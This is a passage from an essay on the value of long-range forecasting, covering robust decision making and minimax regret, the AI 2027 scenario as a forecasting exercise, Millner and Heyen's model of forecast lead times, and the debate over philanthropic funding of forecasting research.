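The team demonstrated the procedure on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. Fixed policies, from keeping the present course to a crash effort, all failed in some futures. The most promising policy set environmental targets for the next ten years and adjusted its measures annually to meet them, unless the cost became too high. It did well in a wide range of futures by four standards. Lempert and colleagues did not recommend it to governments, because the model lacked detail and RAND staff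 stood in for the people with a stake in the outcome.

The model doesn't have to predict which future will occur, so the method suits what its inventors call deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the right model or the value of the outcomes. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it for such cases. But the people who build the model still make a judgment about the future when they decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

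### Regret and the sea wall

To compare policies, Lempert and colleagues use regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future would have done:

$$\text{Regret}(j,f) = \max_{j'}\left[\text{Performance}(j',f)\right] - \text{Performance}(j,f)$$

Here *j* is the chosen policy, *f* is the future that occurs, and *j′* ranges over all the available policies. If the aim is to keep costs down, regret is the extra cost compared with the cheapest policy.

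For the town choosing between a low and a high sea wall, the low wall's regret is 0 and the high wall's is 15 million if there are no high seas. If there are high seas, the low wall ends up costing 25 million more than the high one, so its regret is 25 million and the high wall's is 0. The statistician L. J. Savage proposed that people who are vague about the probabilities choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule now known as minimax regret. Under this rule, the town would compare 25 million with 15 million and build the high wall, whereas it chose the low wall when it went by expected cost.

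The answers differ because minimax regret does not use the 0.3 probability of high seas. Under that rule, the town would build the high wall even if the probability were one in a thousand, paying 15 million more to avoid an average loss of 40,000. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and add that members of a group can manipulate the rule by lying about how much weight they give to each future.

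Adding an option that the town would reject can also change which wall it builds. Suppose the town could build no wall and lease out the shore for 2 million, but high seas would then do 100 million of damage. This option's regret in high seas would be 73 million, more than the largest regret of either wall, so the town would reject it. But it would be the cheapest choice in calm seas, which raises the high wall's regret there from 15 million to 27 million. The low wall's largest regret is still 25 million, so the town would now build the low wall instead of the high one.

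Robust decision making also relies on regret, but people can look at the whole pattern instead of only the worst case. Leave the lease aside and suppose that the town could build a low wall on stronger foundations for 13 million and raise it later for 14 million. Its engineers first propose to wait for conclusive evidence before raising it. This works if the sea rises slowly, but fails badly if it rises fast. They then propose to raise the wall at the first warning, which always comes in time but is sometimes a false alarm. The regrets, in millions, are:

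| | Calm seas | Calm seas, false alarm | Slow rise | Fast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| High wall | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Extendable wall, raised on conclusive evidence | 3 | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| Extendable wall, raised at first warning | 3 | 17 | 2 | 2 |

Under minimax regret, the town would still build the high wall, because its largest possible regret is 15 million, compared with 17 million for the extendable wall. But most people would probably choose the extendable wall and raise it at the first warning, since it does badly only after a false alarm. It also costs less on average than the high wall if the probability of calm seas with no false alarm is above one in seven. If high seas have a probability of 0.3 and false alarms 0.1, its expected cost is 18.6 million, less than that of either ordinary wall.

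The decision therefore depends on probabilities again, but the town only has to judge whether one of them is above or below a threshold. Lempert and colleagues also prefer to introduce them late, once few uncertainties remain, and to ask how much the probabilities could change before the conclusion would change. This is easier than estimating the exact chance of high seas in fifty years, but it still requires some forecasting.

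### AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published online in April 2025, was meant both to predict events and to prepare people for them. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more AI research while the United States and China compete for the lead. It has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they keep racing.

Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario and used to research AI governance at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He said the team started at the end of 2024 and wrote one period at a time. When they reached the most extreme events, which the scenario places in 2027, they stopped to play war games and took ideas from what the players did. More than 100 people commented on a draft, and the writer Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more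 engaging. The project took about five people more than half a year.

Kokotajlo told Sun that the team wanted to describe its best guess, not to entertain people or prove a point, though he thought this exact story was extremely unlikely to come true. The team also hoped that others would write competing scenarios, but a contest brought in only about 15, most of them poor. Some details mattered little even to the team. For example, it needed a winner for the 2028 presidential election, so it asked people in Washington and chose Vice President Vance, without any confidence that he would even run.

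He also values what writers learn from the exercise. In one war game, players used advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors, a possibility the team had not considered. Rival governments could then check whether each other's leaders were keeping to a treaty. The president also used the detectors to test officials for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Someone planning for arms control could learn from this without accepting the scenario's dates.

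Eli Lifland, another author, made a similar point in 2026. He wrote that the main value of such work comes from things like new frameworks for thinking, not from specific numbers. The authors still graded the scenario's predictions in February 2026 and updated the grades in July. Anyone who disagrees with a grade can check it against a dated claim, which Shell's readers could seldom do. However, most of those claims had lead times of less than three years, so even excellent grades would be little evidence that anyone can foresee the 2040s.

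Dated predictions can also damage credibility if they fail. A critic who had once been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued that AI 2027's predictions would fail even if they had twice as long to come true, and that this would make people who worry about AI safety look like the boy who cried wolf. He picked out the claim that a robot economy will have filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and said he would bet that it will cover less than 20% of the ocean by the end of 2032. Lifland also thought the robots would probably not get that far by then, but gave them about a one-in-three chance.

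Lifland shared the worry about credibility but was unsure how serious it was. In AI 2027, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027. He expected many people to give the authors some credit even if that happened in 2030 instead. He had noticed that readers often asked whether events were turning out closer to the scenario than they had previously expected, which is a fairer test than whether every date was right. He conceded that readers might be this generous only because events had so far resembled the scenario.

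The view that scenarios prepare people rather than predict holds up better when a scenario gets the timing wrong than when it gets the direction wrong. If AI research becomes largely automated in 2030, plans made after reading AI 2027 may still be useful, and the extra years may even help. If that never happens, readers who changed careers or laws because of the scenario will have made preparations they didn't need, however good its frameworks were.

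### What would count as failure

If accuracy is not the standard, a funder needs some other way to recognise bad work, and scenario planners have suggested several.

Plausibility is one possible test of a scenario. Wack's team at first considered any scenario that nobody could rule out by logical argument, but Wilkinson and Kupers report that he later dropped this test because too many scenarios passed. A stricter test would exclude too many. Managers in 1972 might have rejected an oil crisis as implausible, and scenarios were written to correct that sort of judgment.

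Wack himself judged scenarios by whether they changed behaviour. He thought that most studies of the future were less efficient than a vacuum cleaner, which he said was about 40% efficient and otherwise produced heat and noise. He admitted that his 1972 scenarios had failed to change behaviour in at least two-thirds of Shell's decision centres. He applied the same test to other people's work. His second article, Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, opens with a futurist's set of six scenarios, which he called "beautifully written" but also "impenetrable", because managers would not know what to do after hearing them.

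A funder can check whether a scenario changed behaviour, but the change can be for the worse. If the town builds the high wall because of a vivid story about a flooded harbour, the story passes Wack's test even if the seas stay calm and the town has wasted 15 million.

The consultancy Rohrbeck Heger quotes Wack as saying that scenarios serve to anticipate risks and, more importantly in the long run, to discover options that managers didn't know they had. Managers could test the second purpose by listing their options before and after the exercise and checking whether the scenarios added any.

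Lempert and colleagues think the most serious error is leaving out a plausible future in which the chosen policy fails. They would rather include some impossible futures than miss an important one. Outsiders can look for missing futures without waiting decades. But an analyst who has simulated a million futures can nearly always find one afterwards that resembles what happened, so a match should count as a success only if the analysis had shown what to do in that future.

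None of these tests shows whether a decision improved. To test that, a funder could ask decision makers to record what they would do without the scenarios, then what they changed after using them and which events would make the change a mistake. Shell addressed the last point in its phantom scenarios by estimating what it would lose if it prepared too early. Because a single decision can turn out well by luck, the funder would need many such records, as well as similar groups that planned without scenarios. Controlled studies of scenario planning try to provide that comparison.

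## The view that short-range forecasts do most of the work

A town with an extendable sea wall can put off part of its decision until it knows more. If most long-range plans work like that, planners may do well with good short-range forecasts even though nobody can forecast the distant future accurately. Millner and Heyen modeled this idea mathematically in a 2017 working paper, and the final version, *Prediction* (2021), came out in an economics journal.

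Millner and Heyen think people often confuse being very uncertain about the long run with needing better forecasts of it. Their *Prediction* (2018), a draft of the article, takes an example from Lindh (2011), who wrote that estimating whether a pension system is sustainable requires forecasts several decades ahead. Millner and Heyen reply that a government can change payroll taxes as the future unfolds. It may eventually need to know a lot about the 2050s, but it will have much better forecasts of that decade by the late 2040s.

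### Adjusting as forecasts arrive

The 2017 paper introduces Anna, the imaginary head of a disaster relief organisation on the American east coast. On a Sunday she learns that a hurricane will probably reach the coast on Friday. The forecast is reliable for Monday and Tuesday but poor for Friday. She makes some early plans anyway, knowing that she will get a better forecast the next day and may have to pay to change those plans. To work out what hurricane forecasting is worth to her, she has to count the whole series of forecasts and the cost of every change of plan.

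The model follows a planner in Anna's position who goes on planning forever:

1. In each period some setting of the planner's activity would be best, such as a certain level of output for a factory. This target moves, and the planner does not know it in advance.
2. The planner inherits a setting from the period before and chooses a new one.
3. Changing the setting costs money, and so does missing the target.
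4. New forecasts arrive for every future period. Their accuracy depends on their lead time.
5. The planner combines the new forecasts with what they already believed, and the next period begins.

The cost in each period is

$$\text{Cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(X_{\text{new}}-\theta\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\left(X_{\text{new}}-X_{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

where *X* is the setting, *θ* is the target and *α* measures how expensive it is to adjust. The planner tries to keep the total low over all periods, but discounts the future, so a cost one period later counts for only *β* times as much. *β* lies between 0 and 1.

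The adjustment cost is convex, so one large change costs more than several small ones that add up to it. If *α* is 2, moving 10 units at once costs 100, while moving 1 unit in each of ten periods costs 10 in total. The online appendix to Millner and Heyen's *Prediction* gives the example of a firm that faces changing prices. The firm can handle a small rise in demand with overtime and slightly larger orders from its usual suppliers, but for a large one it has to hire people, buy machines and negotiate new contracts. Early warning lets the firm spread the change out. Convexity is a fair assumption for two sceptics of long-range forecasts to make, because it strengthens the case for those forecasts.

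The model assumes that planning goes on forever because a shorter horizon would favor short-range forecasts from the start. A model that ended after two periods, for example, would contain two forecasts made one period ahead but only one made two periods ahead.

The best policy turns out to be a weighted average. The planner gives a weight *a* to the setting they inherited and divides the rest among the targets they expect in the current period and all later ones. The formula for *a* is

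$$a=\frac{1+\alpha(1+\beta)-\sqrt{\left(1+\alpha(1+\beta)\right)^2-4\alpha^2\beta}}{2\alpha\beta}$$

If adjustment costs nothing, *a* is 0 and the planner aims only at the current target. As the adjustment cost rises, *a* approaches 1 and the planner hardly moves. With *β* = 0.97 and *α* = 2, *a* is about 0.505, so about half the weight goes to leaving things as they are. The current target gets about 25%, the next one 12%, and the one after that 6%. The target ten periods ahead gets about 0.02%.

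A planner with an *α* of 2 is already quite inflexible. Even if they knew every future target exactly, the variance of their settings would be only about 11% of the variance of the targets. Millner and Heyen regard an *α* of 3 as fairly large.

### Today's long range is tomorrow's short range

A forecast of 2040 made in 2030 has a lead time of ten years, and one made in 2038 has a lead time of two. The planner will see both, along with those made in between, and each adds to what the planner knows about 2040.

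In the model, a planner who knows more has a higher precision, which is the inverse of variance, and the precisions of independent forecasts add up. Suppose a planner has a precision of 1 about an event three periods away and will receive forecasts with precisions of 0.5, 1 and 4 at lead times of three, two and one periods. They will reach the event with a precision of 6.5, or a variance of about 0.15. The variance would be 0.17 without the three-period forecast and 0.40 without the one-period forecast.

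The early forecast is still useful because it guides the planner's preparations in the meantime. How useful it is depends on the adjustment cost. If adjusting were free, the planner could wait for the last forecast and lose nothing, so short-range accuracy would be a perfect substitute for long-range accuracy. But adjusting is seldom free, and it is hard to guess how quickly long-range accuracy becomes more important as the cost rises.

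### What a little accuracy is worth

Millner and Heyen first calculated the value of a small improvement in accuracy at a lead time of *m* periods, divided by the value of the same improvement at a lead time of one period:

$$R_m=\left(\frac{\beta}{\varphi}\right)^{m-1}\times\frac{1-(a^2\beta)^m}{1-a^2\beta}$$

The new symbol, *φ*, describes how quickly the planner's uncertainty grows with distance before any forecasts arrive. The squared precision of their beliefs is multiplied by *φ* for each period further ahead. If *φ* is 1, they are equally unsure about every period. If it is 0.95, the variance of their beliefs is about two-thirds larger for the target twenty periods ahead than for the current one.

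The 2018 draft separates the formula into three effects. Discounting, through *β*, makes distant benefits count for less. Uncertainty, through *φ*, has the opposite effect, because a little information removes more variance when there is more variance to remove. The fraction on the right is the value of early warning, which improves every adjustment the planner makes before the event. This value grows with lead time, but by less and less. With *β* = 0.97 and *α* = 2, the fraction never exceeds about 1.33, so early warning can add at most a third to the value of a forecast.

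Here are some values of *R* for *β* = 0.97. Each column compares one planner's forecasts with that planner's own one-period forecast, so the figures can't be compared across columns.

| Lead time in periods | α = 0, φ = 1 | α = 2, φ = 1 | α = 8, φ = 1 | α = 2, φ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.23 | 1.63 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.18 | 1.69 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
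| 20 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.97 |

In the second column, where *α* is 2 and *φ* is 1, the planner gains most from accuracy three periods ahead. Accuracy ten periods ahead is worth about as much as accuracy one period ahead, and accuracy twenty periods ahead is worth about a quarter less. With the same *β* and *φ*, the one-period forecast is the most valuable only if *α* is below about 0.26. If the planner discounts heavily enough that *β* is below 0.62, the one-period forecast is the most valuable regardless of adjustment costs.

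In the last column the value keeps rising with lead time, so there is no best lead time. This happens whenever *φ* is smaller than *β*, because uncertainty then grows faster than discounting can offset it. The working paper excluded such cases, but Millner and Heyen include them in the published appendix. The formula for *a* is unchanged there, and the other results about *R* agree with the earlier ones.

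Someone could use the model up to this point to argue for more long-range research. A planner who is far more uncertain about the distant future than about next year would apparently gain most from long-range forecasts, even if they could adjust quite cheaply.

### When forecasts can replace one another

Millner and Heyen call that calculation a "naive baseline". It holds only for tiny improvements, and it doesn't account for how little use a planner with an excellent forecast for nine periods ahead has for one for ten periods ahead.

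To take this into account, the 2018 draft gives the planner a fixed total of precision to divide among all lead times. In the main example, *β* is 0.95 and the forecasts together have the same precision as the planner's initial beliefs about the current period. The planner puts most of the precision into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten, even when adjustment is very expensive. The pattern changes little if *φ* is smaller than *β*, although the simpler formula then favours the long range without limit. Accurate short-range forecasts correct the errors of the long-range ones in time and also help with current conditions.

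The result does depend on how good the forecasts are. In the published appendix, Millner and Heyen repeated the calculation with initial beliefs 50 times as precise as all the forecasts together. One forecast then hardly reduced the value of another, and a planner whose uncertainty grew quickly with distance into the future gave long lead times much more weight. They call the figure of 50 unrealistic because initial beliefs and forecasts usually have about the same precision. This is a good answer for the climate, where most of what people believe about the future comes from forecasts, but a weaker one for subjects in which forecasts add little to what people already think.

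Earlier economic studies looked at narrower cases. In 1998, Costello and colleagues studied the value of forecasting El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, for managers of salmon stocks. They found that perfect information one or two periods ahead could be worth a lot. In 2001, using a different model of a renewable resource, they found that forecasts more than one period ahead had no value. Millner and Heyen attribute the second result to the structure of that model, in which decisions in different periods did not affect one another. Their own model includes such links, so long-range forecasts can have value in it, but short-range forecasts are still worth more in most of their examples.

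A period in Millner and Heyen's model is the time between forecast updates, perhaps a day for the weather or a quarter for inflation. The IPCC publishes its main assessment reports about every six or seven years, so for a planner who relies on nothing else, four periods would be around 25 years. Such a planner would have to discount more heavily from one report to the next, which shifts some weight back towards the near future. Even so, "short-range" in the model's sense can include forecasts that most people would call long-range, and for subjects that change slowly, the model comes closer to supporting more frequent updates than shorter forecasts.

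### Forty-five years of hurricane forecasts

The 2017 paper also applies the model to real forecasts of hurricane tracks, which have become much more accurate. According to the American Economic Association's article *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), 72-hour forecasts now beat the 24-hour forecasts of 40 years ago. Millner and Heyen used US National Hurricane Center records of Atlantic storms to estimate the average error at each lead time in 1970 and 2015. The errors had shrunk at every lead time, and in kilometres they had shrunk most at the longer ones.

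Millner and Heyen then worked out how much of the added value came from each lead time. This is difficult when forecasts can replace one another, because the value of one improvement depends on which others the planner already has. Suppose that better short-range forecasts alone would save 6 million, better long-range forecasts alone 4 million, and both together 8 million. The short-range improvement adds 6 million if it comes first and 4 million if it comes second, so its average is 5 million. The same method gives the long-range improvement 3 million. This average over all possible orders is called the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Millner and Heyen calculated it for ten lead times from 12 to 120 hours.

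For planners with an *α* of 1 or less, much of the added value came from fairly small reductions in short-range errors. Improvements beyond 48 hours contributed significantly only when *α* was above about 4. Even for those inflexible planners, the large improvements beyond 96 hours contributed less than 15% of the added value.

Part of the explanation is that the model measures accuracy as precision, which depends on the inverse square of the error, so a few kilometres matter much more when the error is already small. If one forecast improves from an error of 700 km to 350 km and another from 100 km to 60 km, the second gains about 29 times as much precision. A smaller reduction in kilometres can therefore be worth more to the planner. This fits how planners use forecasts, since someone who has to choose between two neighbouring counties for a relief depot gets little help from a forecast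 that is 350 km off.

The Hurricane Center did not issue forecasts beyond 72 hours until 2001, so Millner and Heyen also had to assume a minimum accuracy for the 1970 system at longer lead times. They based it on the largest error in their data, about 1,276 km. Starting from such low accuracy should, if anything, have made the gains at those lead times look more valuable. A bigger weakness is that all the shares are model estimates, not records of what relief agencies saved.

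Millner and Heyen used the result to question plans for the American weather service. The Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Act is meant to improve forecasts between two weeks and two years ahead. They accept that seasonal forecasts could help with decisions such as planting, but they doubt the value of forecasts two to four weeks ahead, because gains in five-day forecasts had added so little for hurricanes. That conclusion seems hasty, since people who use two-week forecasts may not be tracking storms at all. A reservoir manager who must lower the water gradually before heavy rain could have a high *α* and no good use for a forecast that arrives the day before. By 2018, Millner and Heyen had dropped the hurricane example from their draft and rested their argument on the general model.

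### What the model leaves out

Millner and Heyen openly state the assumptions that make their model solvable. Losses are quadratic, so missing the target by 20 units causes four times the loss of missing it by 10, and overshooting is as bad as undershooting. But a sea wall that is a metre too high only wastes some concrete, while one that is a metre too low lets the town flood. Quadratic losses also mean that the planner acts only on the expected targets and ignores how uncertain they are, whereas an engineer who felt less sure about the sea would probably add a margin of safety.

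The loss also depends only on the distance from the target, not on conditions that year. Anna's loss from putting her supplies in the wrong place is the same in a mild storm as in a terrible one. If some states of the world matter much more than others, forecasts of those states are worth more too. The results are meant only as a baseline for cases without such differences.

Millner and Heyen assume that the targets in different periods are independent, so learning about one doesn't help predict the others. They needed this assumption to change the accuracy at one lead time without changing it at the others. But knowing next year's sea level would help a good deal in predicting the level the year after. When periods are linked like this, a measurement taken now also improves the long-range forecast, and research on a long-run trend may improve the short-range one. It is hard to say in general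 which range would benefit more.

Finally, the authors assume that the planner cannot affect the environment. They consider this reasonable for a small country or a firm adapting to climate change, but not for the world as a whole when it decides how far to cut emissions, since those cuts change the future climate. Their results are therefore no argument against using long-range projections to guide emissions policy.

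Some decisions fall outside the model because the planner gets only one chance. AEA gives the example of farmers, who cannot switch crops if the weather turns unfavorable a couple of months after planting. Irreversible choices, such as where to build a dam, raise the same problem over much longer periods.

### Prediction as a reason for research budgets

Other critics had already attacked the demand for long-range prediction on political grounds. In 2000, Daniel Sarewitz, Roger Pielke Jr. and Radford Byerly edited a book, also called *Prediction*, on how governments use forecasts of nature. They argued that promises of better prediction had helped to justify research budgets while decision-makers needed something else. In a 2009 chapter titled *Climate prediction: A limit to adaptation?*, Suraje Dessai, Lempert and colleagues made the related argument that communities can adapt to climate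 change without accurate predictions if they make robust choices.

The promise of better predictions survives anyway because researchers who offer them receive money, and politicians who pay for them can postpone an unpopular decision until the science improves. A city that floods every few years already has good reason to clear its drains and stop building on low ground, whatever the rainfall will be in 2070. If it waits ten years for a finer rainfall projection before doing either, the flood damage in the meantime is part of the cost of the research, although no budget includes it.

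Millner and Heyen's model adds an economic reason to the political one. The city can act now and adjust later, instead of relying on a poor forecast of 2070 or waiting for a good one. In an interview with AEA, Millner said he had long felt that poor long-run forecasts were not in themselves a reason to work on improving them. He wanted to judge forecasting skill by how it helps people make decisions. According to the article, climate models provide good information about the whole planet but much less certain information about particular places, so a city that insists on accurate local projections may have to wait a long time.

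Many climate scientists disagree. At the World Modelling Summit for Climate Prediction in 2008, scientists said that adaptation required more accurate and reliable predictions of regional weather and extreme events than their models could then provide. Hans-Martin Füssel, who studies vulnerability to climate change, wrote in 2007 that adapting in advance often depends on accurate regional projections. Similarly, the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, said in a 2016 report quoted by Millner and Heyen that weather forecasts several weeks and months ahead "could dramatically increase the societal value of environmental predictions".

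The modellers also have an economic argument. In 2009, Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton found that much of the uncertainty about regional temperatures over the next few decades came from sources that better science could reduce. Because adaptation is so expensive, they thought reducing it could be worth an enormous amount, though they also called for more work comparing the cost of the research with the cost of adapting without it. Millner and Heyen expect that comparison to favour short-range forecasting. Forecasters can often improve a short-range forecast by taking more measurements, while long-range errors tend to come from mistakes in the model, which may take a scientific breakthrough to correct.

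A city that can add pumps and raise its barriers in stages needs a projection for 2070 much less than one that must fix the height of everything at once. Neither side can therefore settle the matter by pointing to how uncertain the local climate is. The summit's claim about what adaptation requires is too general. Advice to neglect long-range forecasts is also too general if it assumes that planners can always adjust.

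Research money is also hard to divide by lead time. A better account of how clouds form might improve next week's forecast, next season's and the projection for 2070, so a funder can't always buy one without the others. In that case, Millner and Heyen's results would not be a reason to reject the project. But they would suggest that most of its benefit to local planners will come from the shorter-range forecasts, and they would cast doubt on a proposal that justifies the whole cost by what the research will reveal about 2070.

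## The view that forecasting research has not earned its funding

Millner and Heyen ask how a funder should divide its money between short and long lead times, but some critics think philanthropists should stop paying for forecasting research. Marcus Abramovitch made this case in April 2026 in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, and he pointed out that he would gain status if people came to think forecasting was useful.

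The dispute that followed is mostly about judgmental forecasting, in which people state probabilities and someone scores and combines them. Most of these forecasts concern the next few months or years. The dispute still matters for long-range work, because forecasters who can check their answers within a few years should find it easier to show that their work is useful than those who must wait decades.

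### A tool in search of a problem

Abramovitch thinks supporters of forecasting start with the tool and ask how it could lead to better decisions, when they should choose a problem first and then ask which tools would help solve it. He compares them to cryptocurrency enthusiasts. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, who is not an opponent of the field, has criticised academic forecasters in much the same way.

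Abramovitch also thinks the field has had enough time. He doesn't object to hits-based giving, in which philanthropists accept many failed grants for the sake of a few enormous successes, but he thinks they have to stop when the successes don't come. His examples of real results are the hundreds of millions of hens that now live outside cages and the roughly 200,000 lives he credits to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. He knows of very few cases in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about anything comparable.

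The pattern of spending makes him more suspicious. If forecasts were useful, he would expect funders to hire forecasting teams or subsidise betting on important questions. Instead, they mostly paid for platforms and software, although several platforms already existed. He suspects that forecasting survives because effective altruists enjoy it. He thinks someone who moves a market from 57% to 53% is mainly playing a game but feels that they have improved the world's knowledge.

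People can enjoy useful work too, so the last point proves little. The point about platforms is harder to answer. A new field may need to build its platforms before it can sell forecasts, but after several years we would expect customers to be paying for the forecasts.

### Checking the $100 million

Abramovitch put effective altruists' spending on forecasting at "near $100M". He later said he had used totals from the spreadsheets of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the grantmaker that funded Hanson's study of software. Readers can partly check his figure against the grants Coefficient Giving has published.

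The largest recipient is the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Philip Tetlock helped to found. Open Philanthropy reported two grants totaling $6,305,675 for the institute's work on the science of forecasting. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates them to December 2022. Open Philanthropy also listed two grants to the institute totaling $10,080,000, apparently a separate award, and a grant of $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts. With some smaller awards, the institute has received about $17.8 million.

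Metaculus, a website where people forecast events without betting money, received about $11.9 million in the five grants that Open Philanthropy listed. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, at the University of Maryland, received $7,993,780 in 2021 to develop two platforms that would answer policymakers' questions, according to Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*.

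Abramovitch's claims about particular recipients hold up unevenly against these lists:

| Recipient | Abramovitch's claim | Listed grants |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Tens of millions | $17.8 million |
| Metaculus | Millions a year | $11.9 million in total |
| Sage, which makes forecasting software | Millions | $550,000 |
| Good Judgment | Millions, with the Swift Centre | $75,500 |
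| Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation | Millions, with Good Judgment | $200,000 |

The Good Judgment figure is for a contract to forecast the spread of Covid-19. Open Philanthropy separately gave $500,000 to support Tetlock's work at the University of Pennsylvania. The Swift Centre's grant paid for workshops for British policymakers, among other things. Open Philanthropy listed that grant alongside $610,000 for Mantic, which works on forecasting by AI. A member of the Swift Centre told Abramovitch that the centre earned most of its income from organisations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions, and he accepted the correction.

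The grants named here, plus a few small ones, total about $40 million. A commenter on Abramovitch's post added that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund gave away $15.9 million in 2025. Even if none of that overlaps with the $40 million, the sum is only about $56 million.

The rest could have come from other donors, from investments in companies such as Manifold, or from grants missing from these lists. The total also depends on what counts as forecasting. Another participant guessed that funders concerned with AI and the long term spend perhaps $10 million a year on forecasting, but thought that even this figure included projects such as AI 2027 and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Abramovitch's estimate may be right under a broad definition, but the published grants don't confirm it.

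Forecasting has to be defined the same way when counting its costs and its benefits. Several defenders of forecasting gave AI 2027, or research on when advanced AI will arrive, as examples of its success. If those count as benefits, their costs should count too. A lower cost estimate also wouldn't answer Abramovitch's main complaint, since even $50 million would be wasted if it improved no decisions.

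### The end of the Forecasting Fund

The programme Abramovitch wanted to end had already closed when he published his post. Open Philanthropy had made forecasting a separate grantmaking area in February 2024 and described the main goal as realising the promise of forecasting "as a way to improve high-stakes decisions".

The fund's last call for applications, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, offered a total of about $8–10 million for AI tools to help people forecast and reason. Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding the fund down and would probably support fewer of the proposals than it had planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

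Its notices give no reason for the closure, so we can't treat it as a judgment of the research. Abramovitch, who had kept a draft of his post for three years, was pleased, but he still expected Coefficient Giving to grant at least $5 million for forecasting in 2026 or 2027. Another commenter thought the change would improve the remaining grants, because each would now have to meet the standards of a fund with another purpose.

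Moving forecasting grants out of a separate budget seems right. A proposal to forecast the risks of AI ought to compete with other ways of reducing those risks, and a separate forecasting budget makes that comparison easy to avoid. The disadvantage is that the grants will now be spread across several budgets, which will make their total even harder to work out.

### The institute's reply

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive and co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute, answered in a long comment on Abramovitch's post, declaring his interest at the start. Abramovitch replied that people who work in forecasting should assume they will overrate it. That is a sensible warning, but it doesn't show which of Rosenberg's claims are wrong.

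The most important claims concern confidential work, about which Rosenberg could give few details. He wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards they need as their systems become more capable, advised senior American national security officials, and contributed to research at British and American government agencies. He also wrote that senior security officials had shown interest in ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems forecast.

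He relied largely on citations for public evidence. The International AI Safety Report and the AI Index, two surveys that policymakers read, both cite the institute's research, as do several newspapers. These citations show that people found the work worth mentioning, but not that it changed any decisions, because officials can cite a probability to support something they decided months earlier.

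Rosenberg's best public example is the institute's forecasting tournament on existential risks, the disasters that could destroy humanity or its future. Participants expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, within a few years. The tournament also suggested that progress on those tests would do little to settle disagreements about AI's wider effects. According to Rosenberg, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better benchmarks partly because of these findings, and the public announcement cites the tournament.

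In this case, at least, a forecast seems to have affected a decision. We don't know whether Open Philanthropy would have invited the proposals anyway, or whether the new benchmarks were worth what they cost. Open Philanthropy was also the institute's main known funder. It had awarded the institute a $75,000 prize for its report on the tournament, and it provided a further $100,000 through a request for benchmark proposals, which may have been this same request. It is proper for a funder to use research it has paid for, but that use is weak evidence that anyone else would pay for it.

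Rosenberg thinks Abramovitch chose the wrong comparison. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can count the nets, whereas the benefits of research are spread among many readers and hard to trace. He would compare his institute with think tanks, or with Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. He added that most attempts to evaluate the impact of such organisations had disappointed him.

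This is a good reason to expect less precise evidence from the institute than from a net charity, but not a reason to fund the institute. Donors can still choose the net charity, and weak evidence for think tanks in general doesn't strengthen the case for this one. A critic of the reply also noted that little of it would remain if AI were left out, and argued that the institute should compete for money with other work on AI safety. Rosenberg broadly agreed, since most of the institute's funding had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting research.

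He acknowledged that the experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) had often underestimated how fast AI would advance, and that the institute had not yet identified the experts whom policymakers should trust instead. It had also recruited too few people who expect AI to transform society soon, which made it hard to compare their record with everyone else's. Forecasts worked best alongside detailed research on the same question, but often nobody had done that research. He was unsure whether the field would have enough impact in future, and admitted that its impact so far had fallen far short of his hopes.

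Rosenberg promised a fuller account from the institute. It does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

### What confidentiality hides

Abramovitch treats the shortage of public successes as evidence that there are few successes. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a success would become public. A ministry that changes its plan after seeing a forecast has little reason to announce that its first plan was bad, and an AI company has even less. If nearly all useful work stays secret, the shortage of public successes is very weak evidence that successes are rare.

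Confidentiality also hides failures, such as reports that nobody read and advice that made a policy worse. The word "informed" covers all of these cases. When the member of the Swift Centre cited its projects for AI companies as an achievement, one commenter suspected that the projects had done more harm than good, but admitted to not knowing enough to be sure. Other readers objected similarly to Rosenberg's claims about the companies' safety policies, because they thought the policies were poor. Full disclosure would settle whether the forecasts had influence, but people could still disagree about whether that influence was good.

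Rosenberg said that the institute had shown its confidential cases to its funders and let them judge the value. This is better than no scrutiny, but those funders had already chosen the project. An independent reviewer could read the same files under a confidentiality agreement and, without naming any company or official, publish how many decisions changed, how large they were, and what the decision makers had previously planned to do.

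### Why accurate forecasts go unused

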